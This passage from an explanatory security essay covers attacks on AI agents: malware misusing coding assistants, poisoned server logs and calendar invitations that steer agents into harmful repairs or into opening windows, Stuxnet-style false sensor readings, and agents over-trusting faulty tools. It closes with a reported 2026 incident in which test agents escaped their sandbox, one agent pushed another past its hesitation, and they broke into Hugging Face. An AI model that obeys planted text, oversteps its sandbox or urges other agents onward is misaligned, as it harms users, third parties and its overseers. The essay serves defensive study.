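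This argument is correct for a fully controlled host. But the Nx malware had only the developer's permissions, and it was a fixed program that could not adapt to failures. Simple limits, such as Gemini's restriction to the project folder, therefore stopped it on many machines. Confirmation prompts were less effective because the malware could turn them off. They would be harder to bypass if only an administrator could disable them, though the survey of coding risks warns that approval can also become worthless if the command or files change before the agent acts.

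Even an attacker with full control can take only what the computer holds or can reach. Strumpflohner advises developers to keep fewer secrets on their machines and to avoid storing tokens as plain text. Google Cloud recommends tokens that expire quickly and work only for particular repositories, a step towards credentials limited to a single task. The second wave of the Nx attack began on 28 August, more than a day after the first tokens leaked, so tokens that lasted only a few hours would mostly have expired by then.

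The Nx team has since removed the long-lived token that started the attack. It now publishes through a direct trust arrangement between GitHub and npm, and a person must approve each release with a second factor.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes going further by tying an agent's keys to hardware, so that malware could not copy them for use elsewhere. Malware that stayed on the machine might still get the hardware to use a key, but Ganesan's design also requires a person to use a second device to approve high-risk actions. The design could have protected the victims' GitHub and cloud accounts, but the malware could still have read the files on their computers.

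Monitoring can help as long as the attacker cannot switch it off. Google Cloud recommends watching AI assistants as closely as administrators' command-line tools and looking for unusual behaviour, such as an assistant compiling lists of sensitive files. VPNLab.io's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which monitoring worked. A file planted in a customer's Downloads folder led a coding agent to try to install a malicious package, and monitoring by the security company Forever Security blocked the installation before the package could run. When Forever Security tested the trick itself, OpenAI's Codex ran the attacker's command more than 90% of the time. The company has a commercial interest in showing that monitoring is necessary, but such a high rate is a good reason not to rely on the agent to refuse.

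## Two experiments with poisoned inputs: server logs and calendar invitations

In the Nx attack, malware already running on the developer's computer started the coding assistant. An attacker can also steer an agent without compromising the computer it runs on, by writing to something the agent reads. Two studies from 2025 tested this. In one, agents that repair servers read error logs containing text from outsiders. In the other, Google's Gemini assistant read a calendar invitation and then opened the windows of an apartment. The researchers did not have to break into anything first, because a public website has to accept requests from strangers and a useful calendar has to accept invitations from other people.

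### Agents that repair servers

When a large website fails, engineers look for the cause in its telemetry, which includes logs of individual events, measurements such as memory use, and traces that follow a request from one program to the next. Some companies now give this work to AI agents, a practice called AIOps (AI for IT operations). An alarm typically starts the agent, which reads the telemetry, settles on a cause and proposes a repair. Schneier (2025), in *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data*, notes that some of these tools also carry out the repair automatically.

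Part of this telemetry comes from outsiders. When a visitor's request fails, the application usually records some of what the visitor sent, because engineers may need it to find the fault. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use these records to choose the repair. Their attacker knows nothing about the system's internal workings and can only send requests to its public website, whereas earlier studies of poisoned telemetry had assumed an intruder already inside the system.

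The team tested two agent designs on three realistic test applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. Each design ran on both OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In each trial, the attacker wanted the agent to install software from an untrusted source, return to a version with known security flaws, or weaken a security setting. The team tried each of the 36 combinations five times, and the agent chose the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 trials.

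An attack counted as successful if the agent submitted the harmful repair as its solution, so an engineer who had to approve repairs could still have refused it. However, the agents often added correct details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the server software. These details made the false diagnosis more convincing, and a tired engineer might well accept it.

The attack worked in 97% of trials on the social network and 82% on the hotel service, whose telemetry recorded much less of what visitors sent. GPT-4.1 chose the harmful repair in 84% of trials, compared with 96% for GPT-4o. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that smarter models are safer, though even the most resistant agent they tested failed in 82% of trials.

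They also tried ten standard prompt injections on the agent and application that had been easiest to attack. None worked, and in more than half the runs the agent recognised the text as malicious. The attacks that had worked gave the agent false evidence about the fault without openly trying to replace its task. They were more like the wrong account number on the architects' invoice than the hidden instruction, although they also recommended an action.

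Software that looks for prompt injections also failed because of this difference. Detectors from Microsoft and Meta missed every attack, and a third, DataSentinel, caught 15%. The detectors look for text that diverts a model from its task, but the injected text appeared to help with the task. Their training on ordinary prose probably also made them worse at judging logs.

### A filter for log data

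Pasquini and colleagues then built a filter, AIOpsShield, that removes outsiders' text before the agent reads it. The filter relies on the regular structure of telemetry. A program records every failed login in the same form, changing only a few parts, such as the time and the username.

Before the agent goes into service, the filter's setup program sends a harmless marker through every input it can find, then searches the telemetry for the marker. Outsiders can write to any field where the marker appears, so the program labels those fields as untrusted. When the agent requests a log, the filter replaces the contents of each untrusted field with a neutral name such as "User#12". The same contents always get the same name, so the agent can still see that one visitor caused forty errors. Engineers can read the original log.

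This is a provenance label for a single field. A label on the whole log would be much less useful, since it would correctly record that the log came from the company's own server.

The team repeated its attacks with the filter in place, and none succeeded. To test whether the filter hindered ordinary repairs, the team gave one agent 12 repair tasks, three times each, without any attack. The agent completed 18 of 36 runs without the filter and 17 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. But these tasks involved faults like a wrong network port or a missing database account, where visitors' text hardly matters. The filter could hinder repairs more when one customer's unusual input crashes a program, because the engineer may need exactly the text that the filter hides.

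The team acknowledges other limits to the filter. The setup program may overlook an input, and some telemetry has no regular structure. A language model writes the patterns that recognise each kind of entry, so the team advises engineers to check them. An attacker who compromises one of the agent's tools, or a supplier, can reach the agent without going through the filter.

The team also repeated the original attacks instead of designing new ones to get round the filter. An attacker who knew about the filter would look for an input that its setup had missed. The team thinks the defender has the advantage here because they can read the application's code. That is reasonable for a company that wrote its own application, but less so for one that runs open-source software, whose code attackers can also read. An attacker who controls the server can also falsify the fields that the filter trusts,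 just as one who controls a sensor can falsify its readings.

### How newer models handle poisoned logs

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026 on logs and error reports in Amazon's cloud. The models had tools to read this material and run commands, but the test intercepted the commands before they could do damage. Each model faced 32 attacks, five times each, and ten harmless records for comparison.

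| Model | Ran the attacker's exact command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command after reading harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 99% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 88% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 63% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33% | 41% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 16% | 58% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12% | 43% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 16% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 0% |

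Some models resist this kind of attack much better than others, but smarter models were not consistently safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4o, and Anthropic's larger model, Opus, did slightly worse than its smaller one, Sonnet.

Sonnet noticed the planted text in 72% of trials and never ran the attacker's command, but in 19% of trials it ran some other dangerous command that it had thought of itself. It never did this with the harmless records, so the planted text was probably still affecting its decisions. Opus ran dangerous commands about as often with an attack as without one, which would worry even an operator who had no attackers. These figures are approximate, because Shah identified dangerous commands by matching patterns in their text and calls the method brittle.

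Shah found that telling the models to report their findings and not carry out repairs made a large difference. Seven of the eight then ran the attacker's command in less than 2% of trials, though Llama still ran it in 30%. Shah recommends a form of least privilege in which the agent has no tools that can change anything, so the operator doesn't have to rely on the model's obedience. For agents that need to make repairs, he recommends human approval and a separate check on each proposed command.

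An agent with read-only access may still produce a false report. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) examines assistants that sort through security logs. The attacker wants the assistant to call a real attack harmless or advise against responding to it. The experiment used artificial logs and one small, older model, GPT-4o mini, but the danger is general. Removing the assistant's tools does nothing to prevent it, because the attacker benefits when nobody responds to the attack.

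Detectors did as badly in Shah's tests as in the earlier study. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both flagged the same text when it appeared outside a log. Amazon's did not inspect what tools returned to the model. Google told Shah that its reward programme for reported flaws did not cover ways around its safety filters. It had responded very differently a year earlier, when researchers showed it an attack on a finished product.

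### Calendar invitations and household devices

That product was Gemini, which can read a user's email and calendar, open apps on a phone and control household devices. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) studied its web and mobile versions and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. The attacker needs the victim's email address and sends an invitation, an email or a shared document. When the victim later asks an ordinary question, such as what is on the calendar this week, the assistant reads the attacker's text along with everything else.

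Google Calendar lets users choose whether their calendar shows invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. Nassi and colleagues expect that most people never change the default. A stricter setting would still admit many invitations from a colleague or a former friend, who may have more reason than a stranger to find out where the user is.

The researchers rate four of the study's 14 scenarios as critical risks: filming the victim through a video call, opening the windows, stealing emails, and a worm that would spread from one person's mailbox to their contacts. They rate two as very high: theft of meeting details, and phishing, in which the assistant shows the victim a link to a fraudulent website. Another four are high: sending abusive messages, finding the victim's location, switching on the boiler, and switching on the lights. Spam, deleted appointments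 and unwanted downloads are medium risks, and disinformation is low. Ten of the 14 scenarios, or 71%, are rated high or worse, although the paper gives 73%.

The researchers ran their experiments on their own accounts and devices and recorded videos of the results. They did not release a worm, but inferred from the theft of emails that one was possible. Google's statement, printed in the paper, calls the techniques "theoretical", although the windows did open in the experiment.

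Nassi and colleagues adapted their rating method from a cybersecurity standard for cars. It combines an attack's impact with its likelihood. The impact score is the worst of four kinds of harm: financial, operational, safety and privacy. Opening a window rates as severe for safety, because a burglar could climb in, and critical for privacy, because someone could take photographs. The likelihood score depends on how much equipment, skill, preparation and cooperation from the victim an attack requires. Nearly every scenario rated "very likely", because the attacker needs only a laptop, an email address and less than a day.

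This score measures how easy an attack is, not how often it happens or how many people it will affect. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* describes such attacks as "exceedingly rare". The ratings are most useful as a guide to what an attacker could do with little effort.

### How the assistant connected a calendar to a window

Google Calendar and the window's controls were connected only because the same assistant used both. Without the assistant, a calendar invitation could not have opened the window.

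Google had put barriers inside the assistant. A main model, the orchestrator, talks to the user, plans the work and passes tasks to specialised agents, such as those for the calendar, email and home devices. Each agent keeps its working material private and returns only its answer. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, so the calendar agent cannot start the home agent directly.

But the calendar agent's answer included text from the invitation. The orchestrator read that text and later started the home agent, which it was allowed to do. This broke neither of Google's rules, because they controlled which part of the assistant could start another, not how the orchestrator interpreted a stranger's text. The architects' printer poses the same problem for segmentation.

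Nassi and colleagues call the result lateral movement on the device. On Android phones it went beyond Google's own services, because the assistant could also open a web browser or start a Zoom call. Gemini's access to other apps played the same role as the overlooked machine that linked the networks at Organization A, but that access was the product's main selling point, so Google could not simply remove it.

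Google had tried to limit Gemini's control over the most dangerous home devices. According to Google's documentation, quoted in November 2024 by the software developer Willison (2024), Gemini could operate lights, heating and window coverings, but sent users to a separate app for some actions on locks, doors, gates and cameras. This is a sensible use of least privilege, but it is hard to list every device that an attacker could misuse. A burglar can enter through an open window as well as a door, and a restriction on home cameras would not stop the attacker who filmed the victim with the phone's camera through Zoom.

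### Google's response and later attacks

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to address them. By the time they published, Google had extended user confirmation to risky actions involving devices, Workspace data or more than one application. It had also improved its handling of suspicious links and detection of planted instructions. Google says it reran the original attacks, with many variations, and the defences held.

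Confirmation is the most promising of these measures because it does not require the model to recognise an attack. In Google's (2025) example, a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini lists them and asks for confirmation before deleting them. A prompt to confirm opening a window would look odd to someone who had only asked about meetings, but less so to someone who often adjusts the house by voice and is used to approving such requests.

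Nassi and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which the assistant cannot start another agent or app after reading outside material unless the user confirms it. They estimate that this and four other measures would together reduce every risk to medium or below. The estimate assumes that an AI expert with a cluster of powerful processors would need several months to get past all five measures. It is not based on tests of Google's fixes or of any working system.

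Google's actual defences did not last that long. In August 2025, the security company SafeBreach, where Yair works, reported another attack. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how text in notifications from messaging apps got past the earlier defences and the attack again reached home devices. According to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*, Google fixed this in mid-November by improving its classifiers, the software that tries to recognise malicious text. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

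Another calendar flaw became public in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that the security company Miggo found that an invitation could lead Gemini to copy details of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could see. Android Authority adds that Gemini gave the user a harmless reply, so the user had no reason to suspect anything. Google has since added protections against this too.

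Miggo's attack read from and wrote to the calendar, so a barrier between the calendar and other services would not have stopped it. A confirmation request before Gemini created the event might have stopped it, if the request had shown the user what the event contained and who could see it.

Google fixed each of these flaws, and Gemini is harder to attack than it was in early 2025. But improved classifiers still depend on recognising malicious text, and both log studies found that such software can miss nearly all of it in an unfamiliar setting. It would be risky to assume that no more fixes will be needed.

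### Internal records with outside authors

Companies usually treat their logs as internal records, because their own servers write them and only staff and approved programs can read them. People think of their calendars in a similar way. In both cases the owner controls where the record is stored and who can read it, but has much less control over who contributes to it. In the log study, the attacker never gained access to the log. The application added the attacker's text as part of its normal work.

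The usual zero-trust checks would not detect this, because they verify which machine sent the file, while the agent needs to know who wrote each part of it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) likewise describes telemetry as a channel an adversary can write to.

Perimeter security can also fail when an email filter quarantines a message but leaves the event from its invitation on the calendar. An assistant that later reads the calendar finds an ordinary entry, with no sign that a filter rejected the email. Zorz (2026), in *Quarantined, but still on your calendar*, reports a sharp rise in attacks on people through malicious calendar invitations.

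Outsiders could write to logs and calendars long before agents existed. Intruders have planted false log entries for years, mainly to hide their activity, but an engineer who read one still had to decide what to do about it. An agent may read an entry and change the server within a few steps, without anyone checking the entry first.

The log filter would not work well for a calendar. A repair agent can usually work without the exact words a visitor typed, but a calendar assistant that hid what every meeting was about would be useless. Because the assistant has to read outsiders' text, its designers need to restrict what it can do afterwards. They can require the user's confirmation, or build the system so that outside text cannot determine the next action. Either restriction would make the assistant less convenient. Someone who asks Gemini to warm the house before the first guest arrives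 wants the calendar to affect the heating, and would have to approve a step the assistant now takes alone.

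## False readings from trusted devices: Stuxnet and the limits of cross-checking

The wrong account number on the architects' invoice was a false fact with no instruction in it. Sensors can also supply false facts, and software that looks for planted instructions will not catch a false temperature or pressure reading. The best-known case, Stuxnet, predates AI agents. This malware, discovered in 2010, sabotaged the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz.

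### What the operators at Natanz saw

The plant enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges, machines that spin fast and can break if the gas pressure inside them rises. Small industrial computers called controllers read the pressure sensors, worked the valves and sent the readings to the control room's screens. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs from the malware's code how an early version of Stuxnet intercepted the sensor readings before they reached the controllers' normal program. The malware recorded 21 seconds of ordinary readings, then replayed them in a loop while it raised the pressure. The operators' screens would have shown a plant running normally. Any automatic alarms received the same recording, so the rising pressure would not have set them off.

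According to Langner, a later version, from 2009, suspended the controller's normal program while it changed the centrifuges' speed. The speeds in the controller's memory stopped updating, so any screen that displayed them would have kept showing the last normal value. Centrifuges normally spin at a constant speed, so a number that never changed looked right. Many accounts say that this version also replayed recorded readings, which Langner says is a mistake.

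Breakages gave the operators little reason to doubt their screens, because the centrifuges were an old, unreliable design. The plant also had a protection system that isolated broken centrifuges while the rest kept running. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, cites officials who put the failure rate at up to 10% a year. Langner thinks the attackers kept the damage low so that it would look like the usual breakages. Nobody knows how much damage they did. At least 11 groups of centrifuges had serious trouble in the winter of 2009–10, but Langner cautions that the plant's problems in 2009 could have had another cause.

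Some evidence did not pass through the controllers. The later version slowed at least 164 centrifuges from 63,000 revolutions per minute almost to a stop and then sped them up again. Langner thinks experienced staff in the hall would have heard this if they had taken off their ear protectors.

### What a signed reading proves

Suppose an AI agent manages a cold store that holds $300,000 worth of frozen fish at −20°C. It reads a thermometer, controls the cooling, releases fish for delivery and can order a contractor to destroy spoiled stock. One night the thermometer shows +6°C for nine hours. Under the company's rules, fish that has been that warm for that long must be destroyed.

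The agent could start by checking that the readings came from the thermometer. A thermometer with a secret key in a protected chip can sign each reading. The signature shows which device sent the reading and that nobody altered it on the way. If the signed message includes the time, an attacker can't pass off an old reading as a new one. Attestation, signed evidence about a device's state, can also show what software the thermometer is running. The chip signs a fingerprint of that software, and another computer compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions.

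These measures would have made the Stuxnet attack harder. If each sensor had signed and dated its readings, and the control room had checked the signatures itself, an infected controller could not have passed off a 21-second recording as current. Attestation might also have exposed the altered program on the controllers. But Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the malware also changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that any pressure read as normal. Attestation that covered the software but not its settings would not have detected this.

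Neither a signature nor an attestation proves that a reading is true. Someone could warm the thermometer with a hairdryer or move it out of the cold room. *Security of Internet of Agents* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, describes attackers who corrupt sensor readings from outside with sound or electromagnetic signals. In each case, a genuine device running approved software would sign a false reading, and the provenance label would correctly name that device.

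### Three thermometers and the median

The company could install three thermometers that report to a collector, a computer the attacker does not control. The collector takes the median, or middle value, of the readings. If they are −20.1, −19.8 and +6, the median is −19.8. The average would be −11.3, so if the collector used that instead, a single false reading would be enough to raise an alarm. If the attacker controls two thermometers and has them report +6 and +7, the median is +6 and the company loses its fish.

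A collector needs at least 2*f* + 1 sensors to withstand *f* false readings. Sorting 2*f* + 1 readings puts *f* below the median and *f* above it. If the median is false, at most *f* − 1 of the others are false, so each side has at least one true reading. The median is therefore either true or between two true readings. With only 2*f* sensors, half the readings could be false and the collector could not tell which half.

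Detecting a false reading takes fewer sensors than identifying the correct one. If at most *f* sensors are wrong, any group of *f* + 1 includes at least one accurate sensor, so the group can't agree on a false reading. Two thermometers can show that one of them is wrong but not which one, and that may be enough if the agent can send someone to check.

The 2*f* + 1 rule requires a collector that everyone trusts. Suppose instead that the store has three controllers, A, B and C, which have to agree on A's reading by exchanging messages. A compromised controller can send "warm" to one neighbour and "cold" to the other. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proved that without signatures such a group needs *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 members, so three controllers cannot tolerate even one compromised member.

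To see why, suppose B hears "warm" from A, but C tells B that A said "cold". Either C is lying about an honest A, or A told B and C different things. B can't tell which, and since A may be honest, B has to settle on "warm". But if A did lie, C heard "cold" from A and has to settle on "cold" for the same reason, so the two honest controllers disagree. With a fourth controller, each of the other three can compare the report it received from A with the two that the others pass on, and take the majority.

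Signatures remove this requirement, because C can show B the message that A signed. But the thermometers can still be wrong, so even controllers that agree on who reported what need 2*f* + 1 readings to get the temperature right.

### Sensors that fail together

These formulas count false readings but do not measure how hard it is for an attacker to produce them. Suppose each of the three thermometers has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. If the compromises are independent, the chance that two or more are compromised is about 0.03%. But if all three get their firmware, or built-in software, from one update server, and an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over that server, the chance that all three are compromised is 1%, more than 30 times higher with the same number of thermometers.

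Natanz had many pressure sensors, but they used the same products and logic, so the attackers could apply one method to all of them. Langner adds that industrial safety systems often have redundant parts, but that their designers never meant this redundancy to withstand a cyberattack.

A shared network can cause the same problem. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes malware from 2005 that altered the results of high-precision engineering and physics software. Normally, an engineer could expose such errors by repeating the calculation on a second computer. But fast16 spread to other computers on the network, so the second computer might give the same wrong answer. SentinelLABS inferred the malware's purpose from its code and has not established what the attackers wanted to sabotage.

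When the company chooses *f*, it should therefore count the separate things an attacker would have to compromise. Three identical thermometers on one network may count as only one. A better second source would be the power company's record of the cooling system's electricity use, or a handheld thermometer that has never been connected to anything.

### Whether agents notice wrong results

An agent might also notice on its own that a reading looks wrong. Several experiments in 2026 tested this by tampering with the results that tools returned to agents.

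Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models through 1,920 trials of 24 tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. In most trials, one tool failed once, returning either an error message or a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%. The agents treated 91.3% of the error messages and 58.8% of the wrong values as problems. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials where the tool had worked, so some of their apparent detections were probably false alarms that coincided with real failures.

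Agents often fail to recover from a wrong tool reading even when calling the tool again would correct it. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 400 tasks that required a chain of tool calls. In one condition, a tool returned a wrong value only on the first call. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when the tools worked but only about 6% in this condition. A prompt that warned of tool failures and suggested ways to recover raised Claude's completion rate to 28% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 7% to 43%.

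A compromised thermometer would probably keep giving the same false reading. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) approximated this in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* by choosing one false answer for each question and writing it into the search results. Across 14 models, the agents repeated the false answer in 68.0% of cases. They also repeated false claims from another model's document summaries in 40.1% of cases, and false results from a program that ran their calculations in 35.5%.

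Even when a model could answer a question correctly without searching, the false search results changed its answer in 56.4% of cases. In a smaller test, four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, repeated the false answer about half the time. Some models questioned the false result and then used it. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in about 90% of the calculation runs where they went on to give the false result. Across the search and calculation tests, agents that gave a false answer warned the user only 4.2% of the time.

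The cold-store agent would be in a weaker position than these agents, because it can't know from its training how warm the room is tonight. Yang and colleagues found that models accepted false search results more often for facts that change quickly. However, the agent could test the thermometer by having someone put the probe in melting ice, where it should read 0°C. An agent that doubts its calculator can similarly give it a sum whose answer it already knows.

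General advice to be careful has had mixed results. Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every tool result, and they noticed no more wrong values than before. In tests on six models, Yang and colleagues found that telling the models to verify conflicting results with more tool calls reduced their use of false calculations from 40% to 30%, but of false search results only from 75% to 70%. Labelling the search results as having low reliability helped about as much as the instruction.

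Specific information about the fault works much better. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) had five models retry tasks they had failed because of tool faults. Ten extra rounds raised overall accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, while a short description of the fault raised it by 25.5 to 35.5. The researchers could describe the fault because they had created it, but the cold-store company would need another way to detect it.

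A conventional program could do part of this job. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a program that checks each tool result against rules, some of them learned from normal operation, and alerts the agent when a result breaks a rule. The agent then decides how to recover. In the cold store, one rule might be that a room full of frozen fish cannot warm by 26 degrees in ten minutes. An attacker who knew the rule could evade it by raising the false temperature slowly. A second language model can also help. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), adding a model that checked tool outputs reduced confident false answers. But if the second model sees only the same thermometer reading, it cannot judge any better than the first whether a plausible value is true.

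Teaching agents to doubt every sensor would create a different danger. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) tested models on sensor data that was always correct and found that they tended to accept a user's claim when it contradicted the data. Numeric sensor data had almost no effect on the models' decisions, so they were not weighing which source was more reliable. If the fish really had thawed, an agent like this might release it for delivery because a worker said the freezer was fine.

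### What to do about the fish

Dumping the fish immediately is the worst response to a single reading, because nobody can undo it. The company should not leave that decision to the agent. It can require a person's approval for every disposal order, and the contractor's booking system can enforce that rule.

The agent can consult a second source within seconds. Reading the same thermometer again would catch a brief fault but not a compromise. The cooling system's electricity use would be better evidence, because an attacker would have to falsify it separately.

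Meanwhile, the agent can stop deliveries and switch on the backup cooling, both reversible steps. This keeps any thawed fish from reaching customers, though some deliveries will be late if the fish is still frozen. Suppose a one-day hold costs $1,500 and sending a technician costs $200. Destroying good fish would cost $300,000, so the $1,700 check is worthwhile if the chance of a false reading is above about 0.6%. This assumes waiting does no further harm. If the fish is only starting to thaw, a delay could ruin it, so the technician should come that night.

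The technician needs to bring a separate thermometer. The people in the control room at Natanz relied on screens that showed readings supplied by the malware. Likewise, a manager who approves the disposal after looking at the same reading as the agent adds very little protection.

Even a reversible response can help an attacker. False readings at every cold store in a chain could stop all its deliveries, and after a few false alarms, staff might stop checking them. The company could reduce this risk by treating simultaneous alarms at several stores as a possible attack and investigating what the stores have in common, such as a supplier or an update server.

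All of these responses begin only after an alarming reading. An attacker who wanted to spoil the fish would do what Stuxnet did and keep reporting −20°C while the room warmed up. The agent would have no reason to consult a second source or call anyone. To catch this, the company has to schedule independent checks even when everything looks normal, often enough that the fish can't thaw between checks.

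## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In the cases so far, people planned the attacks, but in July 2026, AI agents broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment with no direct connection to the internet. The agents got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face, whose platform people use to share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were looking for the test's answers, which they thought Hugging Face might host.

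A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI had left out safeguards that it builds into its products in order to measure the most the models could do. Early experiments after the incident suggest that adding the standing instructions and surrounding software from those products could reduce the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100.

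Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research firms, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis limited to 7 to 13 July. The account of what happened on OpenAI's network before and after those dates comes mainly from OpenAI, which had the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers check its key findings.

### Isolated test runs and a shared package service

Each test run had its own container, a walled-off software environment where the agent could run commands and install programs. OpenAI controlled network access separately, and the containers in this test could not connect directly to the internet.

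But many programs need packages from public registries such as npm, which distributed the malicious versions of Nx. OpenAI did not want its containers to contact those registries, so it ran JFrog's package service, Artifactory, inside its research environment. Runs got their packages from Artifactory, which reduced direct contact with the outside and made installation more reliable.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Artifactory had internet access so that it could download packages. OpenAI had blocked the test runs' direct route to the internet but allowed them to connect to Artifactory, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in that service.

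Artifactory also connected the test runs to one another. OpenAI meant most agents to work alone, and their containers were isolated from each other. But each container was allowed to connect to Artifactory, and agents in separate runs used it to share what they had found.

The agents also influenced each other's decisions. OpenAI found that they did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. One agent paused because Hugging Face was outside its task, and another then set a six-minute deadline and told it to proceed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners had warned that a compromise can spread between agents that trust each other. In this incident, the bad instruction came from another of OpenAI's own agents, not from an outside attacker.

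Many of the runs logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, which showed that a request came from a research job but not which one. This made it harder to give a hacking test fewer rights than a harmless job, or to trace misuse to a particular run. Revoking the credential would have cut off every job that used it. Giving everyone inside a network the same credential is little better than trusting requests because of their network location, the practice zero trust is meant to replace.

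Separate credentials would have made it easier to identify the misbehaving runs and block only those, although the flaws in Artifactory would have remained.

### An alert in June that did not stop the test

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

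OpenAI does not explain this advice, but the responders may have thought the activity was part of the test, since a test of hacking ability produces activity that looks like hacking. OpenAI could have avoided some of this doubt by deciding in advance where to expect such activity. For example, the task would include attacking the program in the agent's own container but not scanning the network around it.

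On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator rights over the service. They took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. By 6 July, OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new research jobs, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and told JFrog about the flaw. The leaders of the response did not know how significant the earlier contact between agents was.

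OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC, agents were on the internet again.

The repair had closed the flaw OpenAI knew about, but the test runs could still reach Artifactory, which could still reach the internet. Any other flaw in Artifactory could reopen the route. Similarly, fixing one webcam would have left the other devices on the same network as the file server.

### The dataset workers at Hugging Face

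When someone uploads a dataset to Hugging Face, programs called workers open and process the files. Hugging Face can't refuse files from strangers, because hosting them is its business. The agents used access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and uploaded datasets that exploited flaws in the workers.

A worker that opens strangers' files is one of the machines an attacker is most likely to take over, so it is a poor place to keep a powerful credential. It needs permission only to read the dataset it is processing and save the result. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents obtained secrets and tokens from a worker's settings.

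According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got from a worker to the machine it ran on, collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services and clusters (groups of machines managed together), and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI counts 41 workers on which the agents ran code. The agents also gained administrator-level access to one connected cluster and a privileged foothold in another, and they downloaded four private code repositories.

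Dividing machines into clusters does little good if a machine in one cluster stores a working credential for another. The stolen Drift tokens undermined the separation between companies in the same way. To know how far an intruder could get, a company has to list what each machine's credentials give access to, as well as which other machines that machine can connect to.

The damage to Hugging Face's customers was small. The agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test, and read some operational records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. The agents' goal probably limited the damage more than Hugging Face's defences did. An intruder with the same access who wanted to cause harm might have done much more.

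Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to separate real signals from noise, connected the signs of a break-in. But Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the system failed to alert the on-call team. The agents entered the production systems on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday.

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from a period of four and a half days, or more than 160 an hour. It used language models to analyse the log, and estimates that they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

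Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and check such a model before they need one. This is good advice, though a more deliberate attacker could have misled the model by filling the log with false leads.

### How the two companies connected their investigations

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. It knew that AI agents were responsible, but not whose they were or which model they used. The agents had launched the attack from a program they had taken over, not directly from OpenAI's network. A customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left the program open to anyone.

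The next day, while its agents were still running, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity connected with Artifactory's permissions. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the start of the shutdown, the agents read 956 secrets from a store in OpenAI's cloud, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

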